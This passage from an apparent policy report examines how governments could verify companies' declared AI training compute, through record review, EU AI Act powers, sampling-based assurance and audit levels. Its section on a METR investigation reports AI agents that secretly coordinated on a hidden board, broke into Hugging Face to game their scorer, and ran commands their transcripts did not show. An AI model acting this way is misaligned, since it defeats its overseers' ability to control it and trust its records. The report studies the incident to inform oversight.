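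Recalculation is better at exposing figures that can't be right. If company X claimed to have performed 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips in 30 days, its utilisation would be about 116%, which is impossible. If it reported 300 days, utilisation would be about 12%, and officials could ask why such expensive chips had done so little. Perhaps most of them were busy with other work, or perhaps the declared total is too low. A company that lies therefore has to keep every number within a believable range. This takes some skill, but the company's own engineers already have the access they need to do it.

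### Records from outside the company

Officials can depend less on company X by getting some of the inputs from organisations it doesn't control. They need to ask those organisations directly, because an electricity bill that company X hands over counts as one of its own documents. This remains documentary review because officials don't gather evidence at the company.

The chip maker's sales records can confirm how many chips of each type company X bought. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies are involved in making chips. But sales records only give an upper limit on how much computation the purchased chips could have done. At their theoretical peak, 100,000 chips could perform 7.5 × 10^26 operations in 87 days, so the records would be consistent with a total of 3 × 10^26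 operations or twice that. Company X may also have resold some chips or borrowed others. If a company designs its own AI chips, as Google does, the nearest outside records belong to the factory that makes them.

Electricity records help officials check the dates. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and the cooling. The run would then need 140 megawatts, or about 290 gigawatt-hours over 87 days. If the chips had run at that load for 174 days, the utility's meter readings would show it, and company X would have to explain the other 87 days. It could say that the chips were serving customers. According to the same report, it is difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to conceal it. Some data centres also generate their own power, in which case officials would have to ask for fuel delivery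 records.

Cloud invoices are more precise. If company X rents its chips, the cloud company's bills for this run should add up to about 209 million chip-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. But the invoices may not be independent evidence, because cloud companies are often close to their largest customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A developer that uses its own data centres receives no cloud invoices.

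Export licences for chips that cross certain borders name the buyer and the permitted quantity. The seller may ship fewer chips than permitted, or none, and a company that buys domestically needs no licence. A rival state could find the licences unusually persuasive if its own officials issued them, because it would not have to rely on the declaring state's account of their contents.

Together, these records could confirm most of the declared chips and much of the declared time. Officials would still have to rely on company X for utilisation, the number of tokens and, unless it publishes the model so that anyone can count them, the number of parameters. If outside sources confirm the chips, peak speed and dates, and utilisation is between 30% and 50%, officials could say that the declared figure is plausible to within about a quarter.

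### What the EU makes companies document

The EU's AI Act gives officials most of the inputs for both calculations. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated each model. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the number of parameters, details of the training data, the compute used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Companies must also write documentation for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

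Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of these models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must also notify the Commission while still developing such a model. Company X's run is 30 times over the threshold, so European officials should hear of it before the model is released. California's SB 53 does not provide for this early notice. But the guidelines describe the duty to notify for companies that train a model in order to place it on the market, so the Commission might not hear of a model that a company intends to keep entirely to itself.

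Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation, which has space for the amount of compute and how it was measured. Under the safety and security chapter, companies send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including the results of their risk assessments. This report is the European document closest to line (b). The European Commission warns that companies that don't follow the code should expect more requests for information, because its officials will know less about how those companies comply.

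The guidelines also settle some of the questions of definition that line (a) leaves open. Companies should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning. If a company generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. It may also leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory, even though a counter on the chip would record them. Two honest people could therefore report different totals for the same run, and a rival who didn't know the counting rules might mistake the difference for a lie. A government that adopted these rules would also need to list parent models separately, or line (c) would not cover them.

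Companies may use any estimation method, but they must document their assumptions and believe that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 3 × 10^26, this allows a true value anywhere from 2.1 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26, slightly wider than the range from assuming utilisation of 30% to 50%. The margin does little harm in the EU, where officials mainly want to know whether a model is above 10^25, but it would be far too wide for a treaty with a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26. The Commission justifies the margin partly by pointing out that companies may have to estimate before training is complete, so states could reasonably demand a closer figure once training ends.

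### The AI Office's new powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these powers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

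The AI Office can now demand documents and other information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under draft procedural rules, the five-year limit for imposing fines would restart after any of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A manager who signed a false answer would then have to worry for longer that it could lead to a fine.

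The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

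The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office first read documents the two companies had volunteered and judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Still, the documentary review worked as intended, since officials found gaps in the documents and could legally require more.

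Officials no longer have to rely only on company management for information. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on the models. An engineer could tell officials that a declared run lasted 174 days, which they would never find by recalculating. But the office has limited capacity to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

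The powers the Commission lists in its guidelines do not include entering a data centre. The EU also could not simply send a company's file to a rival state, because the act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A government under a similar duty could still declare a figure and describe the review behind it, but it would need a further legal basis to show the rival the file.

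### When two states declare the same transfer

Some facts leave evidence in two countries, so a rival can compare the two governments' declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on such comparisons for many years. Its members declare annually how much of each listed chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, compare the exporter's total with the importer's. As with AI, much of the information comes from companies. Britain's declarations, for example, draw on submissions from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

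The two states involved in a chemical transfer usually declare different totals. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW (2025) found 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which have both industrial and military uses, in quantities large enough that states had to declare them. The two states' declarations did not match for 567 of these transfers (70%), involving 89 countries. Small differences don't count as mismatches. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the totals have to differ by more than 30 tonnes.

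Most of the known causes of transfer discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Officials enter kilograms as tonnes, or litres as kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. Some officials pick the wrong chemical, or declare the weight of a whole mixture when only part of it is a listed chemical. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear in different years' declarations, causing a mismatch in both years. Exporters sometimes name a country that the goods only passed through, and governments may not know what enters their free ports.

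States also apply the rules differently. In one of the OPCW's examples, two governments collect reports only from companies that individually trade at least a tonne of a chemical. Several small exporters in the first country fall below that limit, but some of their customers in the second do not, so the first government declares 1.2 tonnes and the second 2.6. The OPCW reviewed the mismatches for 2015 and found that such differences in national rules and data collection were the most common cause, according to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017). Members had already tried to reduce the problem in 2008 by agreeing on a definition of "import", according to a WTO publication.

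When the OPCW finds a mismatch, it writes to the states concerned. They reply on a form, choosing a cause from a fixed list and entering any corrected quantity, which the OPCW can treat as an amendment to the declaration. The list includes "not identified", for a state that has checked its figure and found no error, so the mismatch remains if both states choose it. A government reviewing company filings could copy this process, because a fixed form makes it harder to avoid the question and leaves a record of what changed.

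Because the two states' declarations disagree for 70% of large transfers, a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, and someone who diverted chemicals on purpose could hope to pass it off as a clerical error. The results for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, are much better. Both states declared 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023, and only the receiving state declared the other. These transfers are rare, and states have to notify the OPCW of each one, whereas the Schedule 2 and 3 figures are annual totals from many companies. Governments that wanted to compare exports and imports of AI chips would therefore do better to report each large shipment, ideally with serial numbers, than to exchange annual totals. They would also have to agree on whether to count chips or servers and how to treat goods in transit.

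Such a comparison could support the number of chips in line (a) but not the rest of the calculation, because a shipment involves two governments and a training run normally involves only one. If a company rents chips abroad, however, a second government could declare its use of them.

### Test results and undeclared runs

For line (b), officials can check that company X's report specifies the test and its conditions. They can notice that the company allowed ten attempts at each task, down from a hundred for an earlier model, and ask why. They can't tell from the documents how hard the testers tried, or whether they tested the model company X now uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists ensuring that an evaluation is effective and that it covers the right model among the main difficulties in checking evaluations between states. A report by outside testers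 would make officials less dependent on company X, but the Commission expects such testers to use inconsistent methods at first.

Line (c) is harder to check from documents. Suppose company X owns 150,000 chips of the type in the example. In a year they provide about 1.3 billion chip-hours, of which the declared run used 209 million. A run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation takes only about 69 million, so the remaining time would allow 15 undeclared runs of that size. Company X can file a log that assigns the time to serving customers, research and maintenance. Officials would need to account for about 94% of the remaining chip-hours before they could exclude even one hidden run on these chips. They can add up the log, but they can't tell from documents alone whether an entry marked "customer service" was really training. The log also covers only the chips officials know about, and finding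 others may require inspectors or intelligence.

Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty give some idea of how much declarations leave out. After 108 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led inspectors to visit three plants that did not qualify for inspection.

Syria's omissions were much more serious. After it joined the treaty in 2013, OPCW staff questioned it about gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, and Syria amended the document 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, and activities involving six previously undeclared chemical warfare agents. Of the 26 issues the staff raised, 19 were still open at the end of 2024. The staff had far more access than a desk reviewer, including inspections and laboratory samples, but the OPCW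 did not consider itself able to clarify the full extent of the programme until after Syria's president fled in December 2024.

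## Limited assurance from sample tests

A checker who gives limited assurance goes beyond the papers a company has filed by questioning staff, comparing the declared figure with other information, and testing some of the underlying records. A reader of the result knows that somebody has made some checks inside the company, but not extensive ones.

### What the checker does

ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner giving limited assurance to identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise and focus on them. In line (a) of the example declaration, company X's engineers are most likely to make mistakes in accounting for utilisation and for work that chips repeated after crashes. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would have to assess the risks across the whole figure and respond to each one.

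Asking questions is the easiest step. The practitioner might ask the engineers who ran the chips how they counted operations after a crash, and ask the manager who signed the form whether anyone else had checked the total. Spoken answers are weak evidence, but if two engineers describe the counting differently, the practitioner knows to examine it more closely.

Next, the practitioner looks for figures that don't fit the pattern. If company X's chips averaged 40% utilisation in most weeks of the run and 15% in one, the company should be able to explain the difference. There may have been a power failure, or the company may have used the chips for something else that week.

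Finally, the practitioner tests a sample. Suppose company X's log has one entry for each hour of the 87-day run, or 2,088 entries. The practitioner picks 20 of them, obtains the raw readings from the chips for those hours, and recalculates the operations.

Even if all 20 entries are correct, the practitioner lacks the evidence to say that the declared total is right. The practitioner can truthfully report only the search and its result, so the conclusion takes the form "nothing came to our attention". That statement can be true even when company X's figure is false, as long as the practitioner did the work described and saw no sign of the error.

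The IAASB does not set a minimum number of hours, tests or visits. One firm might spend two days at company X, interview four people and look at a chart of weekly utilisation, while another might stay three weeks, test 59 log entries and send its own technician to read the electricity meters. Both could sign an identically worded conclusion. If company X chooses and pays the firm, it has a reason to prefer the two-day check. A government that commissions the check can prevent this by specifying the sample size and site visits in the contract.

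### The audit risk model

Multiplied together, inherent, control and detection risk give the engagement risk. Auditors call this equation the audit risk model.

The practitioner can't change inherent or control risk, only the tests. In planning the work, the practitioner therefore uses the equation backwards, by choosing a tolerable engagement risk and working out what share of errors the tests may miss:

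detection risk = engagement risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

The percentages here are illustrative, because the standards do not set any. In the earlier example, inherent and control risk together left a 10% chance that company X's figure was wrong before the practitioner tested it. If the practitioner accepts an engagement risk of 5% for limited assurance, the tests can miss up to half of the remaining errors, compared with up to one in ten if the accepted risk is 1% for reasonable assurance.

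A reader mainly wants to know how likely the figure is to be wrong despite a clean conclusion. Out of 1,000 declarations like this one, 900 would be right and 100 wrong. Limited assurance would let 50 of the wrong ones through, so about 5% of its 950 clean conclusions would be mistaken. Reasonable assurance would let 10 through, or about 1% of its clean conclusions.

A rival might be much more suspicious and think there is an even chance that company X's managers are lying and that internal checks won't stop them. It would then start by assuming that 500 of the 1,000 figures are wrong.

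| Reader's starting view | Chance the figure is wrong with no check | After clean limited assurance | After clean reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X is probably honest | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Company X is as likely as not to be lying | 50% | 33% | 9% |

The second row still overstates the assurance that both levels provide, because it assumes that the tests catch a deliberate lie as often as an honest mistake, although a liar can prepare for them. Even on that assumption, limited assurance leaves the suspicious rival with a one in three chance that the figure is false. It is much more useful to a reader who was already fairly confident.

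### How many records to test

The chance that a random sample contains at least one wrong record depends on the share of records that are wrong and on the size of the sample. If 5% of the entries in company X's log are wrong, one randomly chosen entry has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that 20 entries are all correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The practitioner therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. In general:

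chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − share of wrong records)^(number tested)

| Entries tested | If 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The length of the log hardly affects the practitioner's detection risk as long as the log is much longer than the sample. If 5% of the entries contain errors, the detection risk is 36% with a sample of 20 and 5% with a sample of 59, so a fairly small amount of extra work can move a test from limited assurance towards reasonable assurance.

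Sampling suits line (a) fairly well because the chips can perform only a limited number of operations in an hour, so a company can hide little in any one entry. If the chips worked at a steady rate, a company hiding 5% of the run would have to falsify at least 5% of the hours, and a sample of 59 would probably include at least one of them. If it slightly understated every entry instead, the first accurate test would expose it. Sampling offers less protection for financial accounts, where a single false invoice can be worth millions.

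These percentages hold only if the practitioner chooses the entries at random. Company X must not choose them, or find out which ones will be tested early enough to prepare them. Many auditors prefer to pick the largest or most unusual entries. They may catch more errors that way, but they can't calculate what the untested entries probably contain.

The practitioner must also be able to recognise a wrong entry. The IAASB distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) from its appropriateness (its quality), and a larger sample adds only quantity. If company X's engineers have doctored the raw chip readings to match the log, a practitioner could test all 2,088 entries and find nothing wrong.

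### Runs that are not on the list

Suppose company X declares 12 training runs but has made 13. A practitioner who samples from the declared runs cannot select the undeclared run, even by testing all 12, because it isn't on the list. A perfect result would show that the 12 declared runs happened as described, but would provide no evidence for line (c).

Financial auditors face this problem when they check a company's unpaid bills. They can confirm that recorded debts are real by picking entries from the company's books and looking for the invoices. But to find debts the company has left out, they have to start from records outside the books, such as later bank payments or suppliers' statements, and look for the matching entries.

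For AI, the practitioner could sample chip-hours. With the 150,000 chips of the earlier example, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would take a little over 5% of company X's chip-hours for the year. If the practitioner chose 59 chip-hours at random and could establish what each chip was doing in that hour, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including part of the hidden run. This looks like a surprisingly easy way to support line (c).

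But the practitioner faces the same two obstacles as an official reading company X's log. To establish what a chip was doing, the practitioner needs evidence that company X could not have prepared. The sample also can't include chips missing from the inventory, such as ones the company rented abroad.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outside investigators have already tested a frontier developer's records under time pressure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent two employees, with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done, and published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators questioned staff, compared sources and tested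 samples, and they described the limits of their work in unusual detail. However, the result is not an assurance report, because they did not follow an audit standard or give a conclusion on any statement by OpenAI. Their remit also excluded confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, though they had planned only the first visit, of two days. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received two main sets of data. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had secretly set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their written reasoning. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

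The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's account also shows that the assurance a sample gives depends heavily on who selects it. For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, and pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR says the wider data greatly strengthened the report.

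To check how complete the new set was, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough for this, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the sample would have included at least one of them 99.4% of the time. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it had covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

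But the 100 messages all came from one board, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere. METR found signs that they had passed files to one another through outside services. It believes that such channels carried only a small minority of the traffic, but a sample from the main board could not have confirmed this, just as a sample of declared runs can't reveal an undeclared one.

The records were not entirely reliable either. The agents had found a way to run one command while their transcript showed another, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The AI systems under examination had altered the records, apparently without anyone at the company wanting them to, whereas auditors usually worry that managers might do so. A checker who relies on logs from a company's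 training runs may increasingly have to consider whether the AI systems have altered them.

METR wrote that OpenAI had described the transcripts as unredacted, and that METR itself "did not notice evidence of redaction". The second statement is the negative form of limited assurance, and it was probably the most that six days of work could support.

Several other limits came from the terms of access. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies. The investigators could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and had to ask for data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important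 to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting.

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it.

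A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes of the agents' behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a rival government, the more serious weakness is that access depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI was forthcoming this time, but a company hiding a run could decline to invite investigators back.

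### Auditors under the White House accord

The largest American developers have since promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, give their oversight staff enough authority, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls were working, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

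The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

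The five commitments do not specify a level of assurance, and neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Duball reports one in the accord. Stan points out that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for anything from a short list of agreed-upon procedures to a full reasonable assurance engagement. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor needs criteria to judge the controls against, but the companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to put their minimum standards in place.

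Even a thorough audit under the accord would support an AI declaration only indirectly. The auditor would examine a company's controls, which mostly helps assess control risk in the audit risk model. A government could learn that company X has a sound process for monitoring its models, but it would still need someone to test the figure of 3 × 10^26 operations in line (a) and look for the runs that the company denies in line (c).

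### California's SB 813

California has instead set rules for the auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets such an organisation take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its operations or management. The agency's procedures for withdrawing recognition must take account of conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations in audit reports and poor documentation.

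Legislators weakened the bill shortly before they passed it. Amendments on 24 August removed a planned state commission on AI safety and provisions for state safety standards, according to the software industry association BSA, which welcomed the changes but still thought the bill premature. Under the final law, no developer has to hire a recognised organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

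SB 813 does not name a level of assurance. It tells the agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, so the agency could still require auditors to state whether they give limited or reasonable assurance. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered AI audits from then on. Both laws define these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. As with the White House accord, an auditor could do everything the laws ask without checking how much compute a company used.

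### Limited assurance in climate reporting

Governments might hope to start with limited assurance on AI declarations and move to reasonable assurance once companies keep better records. Lawmakers had the same plan for companies' climate reports, but much of it has been dropped.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required limited assurance on large companies' sustainability reports, which include their greenhouse gas emissions. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found the move to that level feasible for auditors and companies. In February 2025, before most of the companies covered had published a first report, the Commission proposed dropping the move to avoid higher costs. Parliament and the member states agreed, and limited assurance became permanent. The same package exempted most of the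 companies from reporting.

In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate rule that would have required the largest listed companies to obtain limited assurance on their emissions from the 2029 financial year and reasonable assurance from 2033. The agency suspended the rule a month later, when opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. A 2023 Californian law, SB 253, also provides for a move from limited to reasonable assurance in 2030, but it is not yet clear whether this will happen.

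Lawmakers could have predicted the cost of the higher level when they wrote these rules, but the companies that would have to pay for it had several years to lobby against it. An AI agreement that began with limited assurance and promised reasonable assurance later would face the same lobbying. States that expect to need reasonable assurance would be safer asking for it at the start, perhaps for only a few figures.

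The EU's emissions trading system requires factories and power stations to surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and verifiers give reasonable assurance on each site's annual emissions. They treat an error of 5% of the total as material at most sites, and 2% at the largest. Companies save money on every tonne they leave out, so governments did not want to rely on a light check. A ceiling on training compute would give companies a similar reason to undercount.

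There is little evidence on what limited assurance finds. Brian Ballou and three other accounting researchers reported in 2018 that companies with outside assurance on their social responsibility reports were more likely to correct earlier figures than companies without it. Most such assurance is limited, so the result suggests that even light checks find some errors. It does not show how many they miss, because that would require a second, independent measurement of the same emissions.

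The methane studies measured emissions independently and found emission factors that were too low. Neither level of assurance is likely to catch this type of error, because an assurance practitioner would normally accept an official factor as part of the criteria and check that the company had multiplied it correctly. Similarly, if an official counting rule left out failed experiments, a practitioner checking company X against that rule would find nothing wrong, however many records the sample contained.

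## Verification from independently gathered evidence

At the highest level, the checker chooses what to examine, gathers the evidence directly and gives a positive conclusion. For line (a) of the example declaration, the conclusion might read, "In our opinion, company X trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, to within 5%."

To give a positive opinion, the checker needs enough evidence that the figure is right, and must withhold the opinion if company X blocks access to that evidence. Company X's own logs are not enough at this level, so the checker would also count the chips, meter the electricity and repeat part of the training.

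*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's science advisers, observes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting by developers, and argues that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

### Attestation by auditors and by chips

An auditor's attestation is a person's conclusion, whereas a chip produces a hardware attestation automatically. The chip signs a short message with a secret key that it holds. The message might identify the chip and the program it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

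A checker could learn from a hardware attestation that a genuine chip loaded a certain program at a certain time. The checker would still have to find out whether the program was part of the declared run, how many other chips worked on it, and whether the total was 3 × 10^26 operations. The attestation is therefore one piece of evidence that an auditor could use in reaching an opinion, and it is only as reliable as the protection around the key that signs it.

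The UN brief also uses "attest" for employees who confirm or contradict what their employer says. If a treaty simply required "attestation of training compute", a government could claim to have complied by sending a chip's signed message, an engineer's statement or an auditor's opinion.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how confident an auditor can be about the risks a company poses. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are rough.

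| Level | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment | Possible in January 2026 |
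| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuous; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; material misrepresentation; large undisclosed runs, if compute accounting is adequate | Extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
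| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden runs, as far as the verification equipment allows | Entirely new forms of evasion; compromised chip supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors use several versions of a model through an external interface. They can read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. They run their own tests, read company documents and interview key staff, but mostly accept the company's statements as true. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

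AAL-2 auditors see more of the model's internal outputs, along with samples of logs, records of how the company allocated its compute, and past incidents. They can remove the model's safeguards, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed. Because they base their conclusions on direct evidence, AAL-2 is the lowest level that resembles independently verified attestation. But they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and a rival would doubt that.

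At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model and may examine any system or decision. They follow training runs and releases as they happen and can read internal messages about safety. Multiple accredited auditors take part over several years, and an oversight body can inspect their work. In the paper's sample conclusion for this level, compute accounting "confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which is almost the same claim as line (c).

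AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several teams, chosen separately and sharing no tools or staff, carry out unannounced inspections. They use hardware attestation, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal unaccounted-for compute. Other specialists attack the verification system to find its weaknesses.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even if every company met that goal, no one could confirm line (c), because neither level can detect an undisclosed run.

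The levels grade confidence in a whole company, whereas a declaration contains individual claims. Brundage and colleagues focus on the company because an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading about the business. The company may use a riskier version internally, or change the model's tools and filters after the auditors leave. A government that only needs to verify line (a) could do so with much less than a full AAL-3 audit, as long as the checker had good evidence about that run.

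### What "treaty-grade" means

The paper describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade". It states that "very high assurance" has no clear definition in auditing, and it introduces AAL-4 to connect auditing with the verification of arms control agreements.

An auditor decides how much risk of error is tolerable and collects enough evidence to bring the risk below that level. Arms inspectors usually ask whether a determined state could break the rules on a significant scale without anyone noticing in time to respond. At AAL-4, an auditor would have to answer the inspectors' question and sign a professional opinion on it.

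No audit standard specifies how much evidence that opinion would need, how to word it, or who would discipline an auditor who signed it too readily. States that wanted an AAL-4 audit would have to settle these points themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to be involved, partly because auditors would need access to national security information. They also expect that the auditors might have to come from several countries.

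### Trials since January 2026

Outside checks have so far been mostly near the bottom of the scale. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported that outside evaluators had mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, the kind of access AAL-1 provides. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticized safety claims for still relying entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies had selected.

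According to GovAI, a research organisation, the heads of frontier AI companies had by then committed to "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get about the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that companies begin now and make the assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would go well beyond AAL-1. But GovAI wants the assessors to start by examining how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what permissions the agents have and how well the models are aligned, so they might not check how much compute a company had used.

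METR's investigation at OpenAI included some of the access expected at AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal transcripts, but it lasted six days instead of months and covered only one incident. Brundage has also founded an institute, AVERI, to promote frontier AI auditing. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

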